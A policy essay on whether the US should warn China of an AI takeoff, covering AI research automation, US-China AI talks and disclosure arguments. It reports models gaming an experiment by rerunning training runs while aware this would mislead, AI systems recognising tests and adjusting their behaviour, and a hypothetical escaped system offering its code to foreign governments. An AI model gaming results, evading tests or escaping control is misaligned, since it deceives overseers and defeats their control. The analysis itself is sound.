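# Should the United States and China Warn Each Other of an AI Breakthrough?

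## The decision a government would face

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. Companies in both countries already use AI to help build better AI. If AI took over most of that work in one country first, that country's AI could pull away from the other's within months, and its government might know this before its rival did. That government would have to decide whether to keep the discovery secret or tell the country it sees as its main competitor.

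In a hypothetical case, the heads of a US company tell the White House that an unreleased system now does most of the company's AI research and that its capabilities are rising month by month. US intelligence agencies see no sign that Beijing knows. The president must decide whether to tell the Chinese government, what to tell it, and when.

The company might come forward on its own, or the government might learn of the system through testing. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating new models, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as "frontier" models, the most capable class. Developers may also ask about a model they are still building. But if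 a company kept its best system in-house and didn't ask about it, the White House might know no more about the system than Beijing does.

### Terms

A takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so that capabilities rise far faster than before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers build a better AI, which then helps more with the next one. Each improvement can be larger or quicker than the last. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement. The loop can run through software alone or extend to the design and mass production of chips. Sceptics cited in the paper reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. A takeoff could therefore continue for months before producing a new weapon.

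A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. This standard is demanding because a nuclear power whose missile submarines survive a first strike can still destroy its attacker's cities, however good the attacker's software is. To overcome that, AI would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could do this, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system's efforts. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. A rival that hears of a takeoff will therefore have to guess whether it will bring a decisive advantage.

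A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is the usual example. A state launches a preemptive attack because it thinks its rival is about to strike. News of a takeoff most directly gives a rival a motive for a preventive attack, since it concerns future strength. It could also give the rival a motive for a preemptive attack if the rival believed that the leader planned to use its new strength at once.

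In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Developers usually use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and the two uses were still causing confusion in December (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The stakes are higher abroad. If an American official told a Chinese counterpart that a US company "has SI", the statement would mean, in official US usage, only that the company has AI, but the counterpart could easily understand it to mean that the company has built a superhuman intellect. Any message about a takeoff would have to define the term or avoid it.

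### How far AI had automated AI research by late 2026

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research considerably, but there was good evidence that it could not yet do all of that research without humans.

Coding was the first part of AI research to be automated. Clark reported in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories now coded entirely through AI systems, and that many also used them to write tests and check the results. He counts this as automating a major component of AI research.

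The most direct measurement comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, a leading US developer, gave METR's staff unusual access to its internal data and researchers for the assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings. Since October 2025, capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast as over the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the findings that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

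Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers saw the redacted material but remained very unsure how to interpret it, since much of it had several plausible explanations.

Results from other tests are less dramatic. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not been exposed to the human paper. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time and had to do everything itself, from the first idea to the final analysis. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting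 for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the original result.

The models' weakness seems to be judgment. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update on public models, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

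These results are compatible. METR assessed the pace of a company in which people and machines work together, whereas Epoch AI tested a machine working alone. A system that writes nearly all the code can double a laboratory's pace while people still choose what to try. By the definition above, that is an acceleration but not yet a takeoff. The hypothetical case would take more progress of the same kind, though perhaps not much more. Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation in which Anthropic's models lead the company's internal research by the middle of 2027. I would not put much weight on the date, but the direction of progress is better supported.

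### What each side knows

In this case, the White House knows what the company has told it and can send its own experts to look, but it does not know whether the takeoff is real. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that reports of a breakthrough can be hard to tell from error at the moment of discovery, and they give cold fusion as an example of a revolution that never came. A company's own word is weak evidence here. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research and found the conclusion inadequately supported. It also thought that a staff survey on the use of AI revealed little about the overall risk.

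A further difficulty, peculiar to AI, is that if the system does most of the research, the company learns about its own progress largely through that system. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models inflated their results by repeating near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Owen and Bye report that the models' reasoning showed awareness that this would mislead. Such behaviour could account for part of an apparent takeoff.

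The White House also does not know whether the system is under control. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour to it, so a clean safety record may mean little. In a passage that Giella quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writes that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement. If the system is safe, Washington would be telling China about an American lead, but if it is not, Washington would be warning of a danger to both countries.

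Chinese analysts can read METR's assessment like anyone else, and must assume that American laboratories have stronger systems than they sell. But they would not know that one laboratory had crossed the line, and would have trouble inferring it from outside. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that the recent acceleration shows up only when one includes unreleased models. Chinese officials would also not know what Washington intended to do with its lead, or whether it had decided.

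The assessment that Beijing does not know could also be wrong. If China had penetrated the company's network, it would have strong reasons to hide that. Washington might then be debating whether to tell Beijing something it already knew, while Beijing watched to see whether it would.

### The options

The president has five broad choices.

1. Silence. The government tells Beijing nothing, tightens security at the company and uses the time to learn more.
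2. A warning only if something goes wrong. Beijing hears nothing about the takeoff itself. If the system escapes, or causes damage that could reach China, Washington reports the incident, perhaps over the line for notifying AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026.
3. Private disclosure. A senior official or the president informs the Chinese leadership in confidence that a takeoff seems to be under way, with as much or as little detail as Washington chooses.
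4. Disclosure with commitments. The same message comes with promises about American conduct, for instance a limit on how fast the company will proceed, a pledge not to use the system against China's nuclear forces, or access for inspectors.
5. Public disclosure. The president announces the takeoff to everyone at once, including allies, markets, the other AI companies and the American electorate.

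The advantage of silence is that the president can end it at any time but cannot take back a disclosure. But silence lasts only as long as the secret does, and hundreds of employees may know it. If Beijing learns of the takeoff from a spy or a newspaper, it will also learn that Washington chose to hide it, and will judge every later reassurance with that in mind. The second option shares this weakness, and it also means that Washington would first tell Beijing about the system during an emergency.

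A government could also use these options in sequence. It could stay silent for two weeks while its experts test the company's claim, then disclose the breakthrough privately, and go public after the two leaders have spoken. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about timing and how sure Washington must be before it speaks.

### Two fears

The government's first fear would be that disclosing a breakthrough could provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war in the past. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless activity. But they think war would become more likely if the other side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, and a disclosure would provide evidence of one.

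The second fear is that the news would set off a panicked race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but news of an American takeoff might change that within days. A government that believes it has only months to catch up has little patience for safety testing, and the American company, knowing that China was trying to catch up, might drop its own precautions. Rendall and colleagues think the worst outcome of such a race is that neither country controls what it has built.

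What Washington says to discourage China from racing tends to make an attack more attractive, and vice versa. If Washington stresses that the American lead is enormous, China has less reason to race, since it cannot win, but more reason to consider force while force might still work. If Washington plays the lead down, an attack looks pointless but a race looks winnable. Silence avoids this problem only while the breakthrough stays secret. Commitments are an attempt to avoid it by changing what Beijing expects the United States to do with its lead, whatever the size of that lead.

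### If China made the discovery

The roles could also be reversed, with a Chinese company reporting to Beijing while Washington knows nothing. Judging by the public record, this is less likely. Chinese companies lead in models with downloadable weights, and in October 2026 the best of those models scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But that comparison covers only released models, and a laboratory in the middle of a takeoff would have good reasons to release nothing.

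The United States has also misjudged its rivals before. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had expected, and Langan Riekhof and Lin say the shock was one of the influences that pushed the United States towards the hydrogen bomb. They describe a similar shock in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek unveiled its AI and undercut the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive models. If China made the breakthrough, American officials would surely want Beijing to tell them early. They would also have to decide whether to believe the message, and whether to respond with a phone call, a crash programme or a strike on a data centre.

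## What the United States and China have agreed about AI since 2024

By early December 2026, the United States and China had reached few agreements about AI. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a line for reporting AI incidents. No published agreement obliged either country to disclose a breakthrough, and there was no public sign that the incident line was working.

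### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open official talks on AI risks. Their officials met for one day in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the safety of advanced systems and China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office. The dispute over restrictions has come up at almost every stage since.

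The one firm result came on 16 November 2024 in Lima. At their last meeting as presidents, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear sentence in their own summaries of the conversation, so neither could later deny agreeing to it. But it was only one sentence in those summaries, and Biden left office two months later.

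### Mythos and the Beijing summit, spring 2026

In 2025 the two governments mostly argued about tariffs, rare earths and chips. AI risk became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies so that they could fix their software before others found the same flaws.

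In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. That helps explain why the Treasury, which has little history in arms control, took such a large part in what followed. The June presidential order gave the Treasury a role in testing new models, and by September Bessent was leading the AI talks with China.

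Beijing's reaction is harder to trace, and it is uncertain whether Mythos persuaded Chinese officials to talk. They had good reason to want warning of the next such model, because Chinese banks and utilities run much of the same software as American ones but Anthropic's launch partners included no Chinese company. Yet the list of outcomes that China published in September does not mention Mythos, and Chinese leaders have spoken more about human control of AI than about hacking.

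Mythos is also a small precedent for the hypothetical case. An American company had a capability that China lacked, and China, like everyone else, learned of it from the company's announcement. Donald Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead five weeks later. This is only mildly reassuring about public disclosure, because a very good hacking tool threatens China much less than a takeoff would.

The Beijing summit ran from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", based on fairness and reciprocity, and a return visit by Xi in the autumn. On AI, the summit mainly prepared for later talks, which did not begin until September. A centre at Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had helped to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

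The two governments also gave different accounts of the summit. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. The White House also reported agreement that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. By September, China's own list of outcomes included a sentence on Iran's nuclear commitments but still nothing on North Korea. When only Washington reports an understanding, Beijing may adopt it later or not at all.

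### The New York talks, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. By the next morning Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

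Later that day Bessent told CNBC that it had. Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" when a safety incident involving AI occurred. Taken literally, this means the line would open only after something had gone wrong. The paraphrase may be loose, but nothing published since has settled the point.

China's commerce ministry was more reserved. On 24 September its spokesman listed the results on tariffs and on new trade and investment councils, then said in one sentence that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not mention an alert line. Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, so the ministry was evidently counting only talks inside the trade mechanism.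 According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, He and Bessent led the two sides. The officials who had discussed AI risk most recently were therefore those who negotiate tariffs, and both had many other things to bargain over.

A near miss at sea may have added some urgency. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report of 18 September that an intelligence analyst with US special operations forces used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he did not know of the matter.

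The New York talks began two days after CNN's report, but neither government has publicly connected the two. Huxiu emphasizes the timing, though a vice-premier's visit takes longer than two days to arrange. The episode matters more as an example of what an "AI incident" could be. People nearly boarded a Chinese ship because they believed a false report, and no model had escaped or resisted control.

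### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published a list of results. The item on AI has three sentences in both lists, and they match so closely that the negotiators must have worked from a common draft. The White House wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

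| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

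The most visible difference is the name of the technology, because China uses the American term "super intelligence" only when it quotes Americans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's list does not use the term. In a November report by Chinese state media, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump proposes cooperation in "super intelligence" (超级智能), while Xi talks about the risks of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

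The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller. The American wording allowed a meeting in October and the Chinese wording did not, but under both the exchange should have taken place by the end of November. In the White House version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that both counted the New York talks as the first.

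In both versions, the United States and China promised only to establish a channel. They did not announce that they already had one, and the promise does not require them to use it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Chinese negotiators seem to have regarded these questions as open. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cites people on the Chinese negotiating side who said that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specifics in November. According to the article, the two sides still had to define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They also had to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a country that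 fails to report. The article's examples are models that escape or slip out of control.

Such a scheme would be poorly suited to reporting a takeoff. If the American company in the hypothetical case still controlled its system, an official could reasonably conclude that there was no incident to report. The channel would become relevant if the system escaped. Neither text forbids using it earlier for a different kind of message, but a Chinese official who received news of a takeoff on a line meant for accidents might well assume that there had been one.

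The same Chinese list includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The list does not connect the memorandum to AI. So the two countries planned one arrangement for AI incidents and another for military crises, and a takeoff that alarmed China's generals could fall under both arrangements.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing few breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the working groups it created. That seems a fair judgment of the AI agreement, which gave officials a reason to meet again but left nearly all the content to be decided at the next meeting.

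### Shenzhen, November 2026

Both sides spoke warmly in the weeks before that meeting. On 23 October Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI and keep its development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

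Bessent set out the American plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, which ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to reduce shared dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. They had made the same promise nearly seven weeks earlier, in September, and Bessent did not claim that anyone had carried it out.

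The promised exchange on testing could help in the hypothetical case. If American and Chinese experts already used similar tests, a claim that a system had taken over most of a company's research would mean roughly the same thing to both. But Bessent spoke of testing models before their release, and the company in the hypothetical case has not decided to release anything, so the exchange might not cover its system.

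The speech got a mixed reception in China. *China Daily*'s editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology. Four days later, on Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department added to these restrictions by further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

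Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting of about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi proposed closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and wanted the technology to remain always under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position leaves room for a bilateral arrangement but not for the universal standards that Wang had proposed in October.

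Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The three leaders affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarises commitments on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but none on AI.

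A day later, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This news came only from the American side. Such an agreement would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to armed force in general.

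Bessent's description of the understanding calls for caution, partly because it shifted as he spoke. He first referred to "any military decisions", then narrowed this to "major military actions", and later described a rule against launching a major operation "without a human being involved". A defensive battery that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first version but probably not the others. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024.

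The other reason is that China has not confirmed it. Xinhua's English and Chinese reports of the meeting include Xi's general statement about human control of AI but do not mention military decisions. The two leaders may well have discussed the matter. But until Beijing publishes a matching statement, as it did after Lima, an American official who relies on the understanding in a crisis could find that the Chinese side remembers it differently or does not consider it an agreement.

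Bessent insisted that the understanding was separate from competition over AI, but in the same interview he defended the new chip restrictions and called for American laboratories to keep their lead. If Beijing learned that an American system was improving itself, it would find it hard to separate the understanding from the competition, because Washington had just cut it off from some of the computing power it would need to catch up.

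### Whether the exchange took place and the channel works

No official had publicly explained by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for November. By 5 December there was no public report that officials had held that round.

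Whether the two governments kept their promise therefore depends on what counts as an exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and Bessent had said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen. The September wording is loose enough that an exchange of views between the leaders could count. Officials may also have talked on the margins of the summit without announcing it. But the two presidents spoke for an hour and also covered Taiwan, farm exports and Iran, so they cannot have settled what counts as an AI incident or how fast a government must report one, and there is no sign that anyone else has.

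Neither government has announced that the channel is open, named the office that would answer, or described a test of it. In September, Huxiu called it still a concept and said China had not made clear who would take the American calls. A secret line could exist, but a government that had one would have some reason to announce it, since a channel reassures only those who know about it. For practical purposes, an American president who wanted to warn Beijing in the first week of December 2026 would have had to use some other route. The two leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, was the obvious occasion to finish work on the channel.

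### What the 2024 nuclear statement can do in the hypothetical case

The 2024 nuclear statement therefore remains the only commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that the two governments have made to each other and both published. American officials preparing a disclosure would probably want to quote it, though how much it would help depends on what China fears.

The statement sets a limit only on who may decide to use nuclear weapons. It does not restrict how capable an AI system may become, how much AI research a machine may do, or how fast a company may proceed. The company in the hypothetical case could go through an entire takeoff without violating it. The United States would violate it only by letting a machine make the decision to launch.

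It also doesn't require either country to tell the other about a breakthrough or about bringing AI into its nuclear command system. The two leaders provided no means of verification. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a launch system is automated or under human control, because that depends on software and procedures that both countries keep secret. Even full access might not settle the question, since an officer who has four minutes to decide and approves whatever the computer recommends is still formally in control.

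The Lima sentence is narrower than the policy the United States had already adopted. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" includes the intelligence and early warning that reach the president. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so a country could let AI produce the warning of a missile attack without violating it.

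The near miss with the Chinese cargo ship shows why that gap matters. Humans made every decision, and they nearly boarded the ship because they believed an AI system's output. A human stopped the operation after rereading the report. Human control gives people a chance to catch an AI system's mistake, but they still have to question its output in time.

The statement directly addresses the fear that the United States would connect its new system to its nuclear weapons and let it decide when to fire. A Chinese leader who had just heard about a takeoff might well worry about that, and an American promise to keep humans in charge would be relevant if the leader believed it. The statement would also help a little if an escaped system fed false warnings to either side's command centres. No agreement between governments can bind such a system, but people who must approve a launch might notice that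 something is wrong.

The statement does not address the fear at the centre of the previous section's case, that the takeoff will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. A US president could use AI to locate China's missile submarines and then order a strike on them, or threaten one, and a human would still be in full control of the decision. Beijing would see the American government itself as the danger in that case, and a promise that humans will decide would not protect China from what they might choose.

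Washington could still build on it. The fourth option, disclosure with commitments, needs promises that China will recognise, and a sentence Beijing has already published is a natural place to start. To address the larger fear, Washington would also have to promise that its people will not use the new system for certain purposes, such as tracking China's submarines or breaking into its nuclear command networks.

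## The case for telling the rival early

Promises about how the United States will use its new system can reassure China only if China knows the system exists. Advocates of early disclosure add that China will probably find out anyway, and that a secret it uncovers will look like a plan for domination. They also argue that China cannot help slow a takeoff or contain an escaped system if it doesn't know about it. Few of these advocates have written about one government warning another. Their arguments are mostly about whether to race, whether companies should work in secret, and how a leading state can reassure the others.

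### How long the secret would last

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that China would probably notice if the United States were nearing superintelligence, since it could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Spies would help too, as they helped the Soviet Union penetrate the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the same comparison in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), writing that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid the bomb from Congress but not from Stalin. When Luisa Rodriguez asked him in an interview whether China would steal a leading American model outright, he called it "quite plausible".

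This evidence is stronger for data centres than for a takeoff. A satellite can photograph a building and help analysts estimate its power supply, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are serving customers or improving the next model. A rival would need a spy or a hacker to find out which. Kokotajlo himself thinks a company could hide its most advanced system from the public for months, and in 2025 he guessed that three to nine months usually passed between a new capability and its announcement. Washington might therefore keep a breakthrough secret for weeks, perhaps months, but it would be reckless to count on secrecy lasting until the American lead was beyond challenge.

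If Beijing discovered an undisclosed American breakthrough, it would be unlikely to treat it as a private company's business. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. The analysts consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. They could also quote American statements, such as a 2024 essay, noted by Katzke and Futerman, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Washington could answer that it had stayed silent only while it checked the company's claim, which would be believable after two weeks but much less so after six months.

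### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against proposals for a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence first. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind those proposals: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If Chinese leaders share these beliefs, they will see an American project as a threat to their state's existence, and may consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less bad than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. The first is that China hasn't grasped what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no rival to race. The second is that the United States hides the project, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work. The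 third is that China believes it could still win, but then the race is so close that neither country has time for safety.

The same assumptions make an accident more likely. AI can overwhelm every other military only if it improves too quickly for rivals to keep up, and the faster it improves, the less time there is to learn how to control it. A system that strong would also let the few people in charge of it overpower the rest of their own government, so a country that raced to protect its democracy could lose it even after winning.

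Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the probability that the rival holds back is *p*, a state can expect an average of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

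The paper calls for a verified agreement not to build superintelligence and does not discuss a warning, but its argument applies fairly directly to disclosure. If Beijing discovers a hidden takeoff, its estimate of *p* will drop towards zero and racing will become its best choice. Beijing has some reason to put *p* above the threshold if Washington instead reports the takeoff and offers to slow down.

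The weakest part of the argument is the payoff of 2 for winning alone. A president who trusts the company to control its system, and doubts that China would attack, might value winning alone at more than the 10 assigned to mutual restraint. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument's own logic no longer supports restraint. The payoffs also treat the two states as equals, though in the hypothetical case one is already well ahead. Katzke and Futerman's argument is most persuasive to a president who thinks the system could be decisive and isn't sure that anyone controls it.

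### What China could do if it knew

A rival that knows about the takeoff can bargain over it before either side has won, after which the winner no longer has a reason to share. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They reason that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

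This gives disclosure a deadline, which is close in the hypothetical case. The president already knows that an American company is ahead, so the United States has less to gain from such insurance than it did a year earlier. It still has something to gain, because the takeoff could stall, Chinese spies could copy the system, or the company could lose control of it. But each month that the secret holds, these outcomes become less likely and the United States has less reason to make a deal.

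*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a scenario in which such a deal might arise. A US company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China, fearing an intelligence explosion, threatens war. The two governments then agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly, and perhaps to give China older models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that China would accept such terms. By warning China early, the United States would be trying to reach similar terms without the threat of war.

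China could also prepare for a loss of control, even if it refused to slow its own work. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed where other agreements fail, and would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superintelligent system knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its designers intend). They also quote a scenario by the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an escaped system sends copies of its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. If the United States had told China nothing, a Chinese agency might take this for a gift from a defector. Knowing about the American system would give the agency some chance of recognising that the system itself had sent the offer.

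### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo addresses his essay to companies and the public, and his main concern is that secrecy makes the technology itself more dangerous. He predicts that a company with AI as good as the best humans at every mental task will hide it while using it to build something stronger. He expects the company to tell the White House, partly to protect itself, because a president who shares the secret will regard a whistleblower as a traitor. The hypothetical case begins at this point.

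Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system can be trusted. Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts, since any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome under these conditions is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. If the system does turn out to be aligned, the same small group will hold unprecedented power.

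He used to oppose openness because he expected announcements to make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese Communist Party will find out anyway. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to develop such a system in secret. Companies would publish their best internal results once their models reached set scores, and would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal models. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe the system is not endangering the public. He admits that this would inform some bad actors sooner, but thinks leaders exaggerate the harm, because most of what the companies would publish is either already known to Beijing or useless for racing.

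That last step is open to challenge. If China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues judge, an announcement could still make matters worse. Kokotajlo's safety argument doesn't depend on whether China is already racing, because more outside scrutiny would help to catch a misaligned system even if the news also sped China up.

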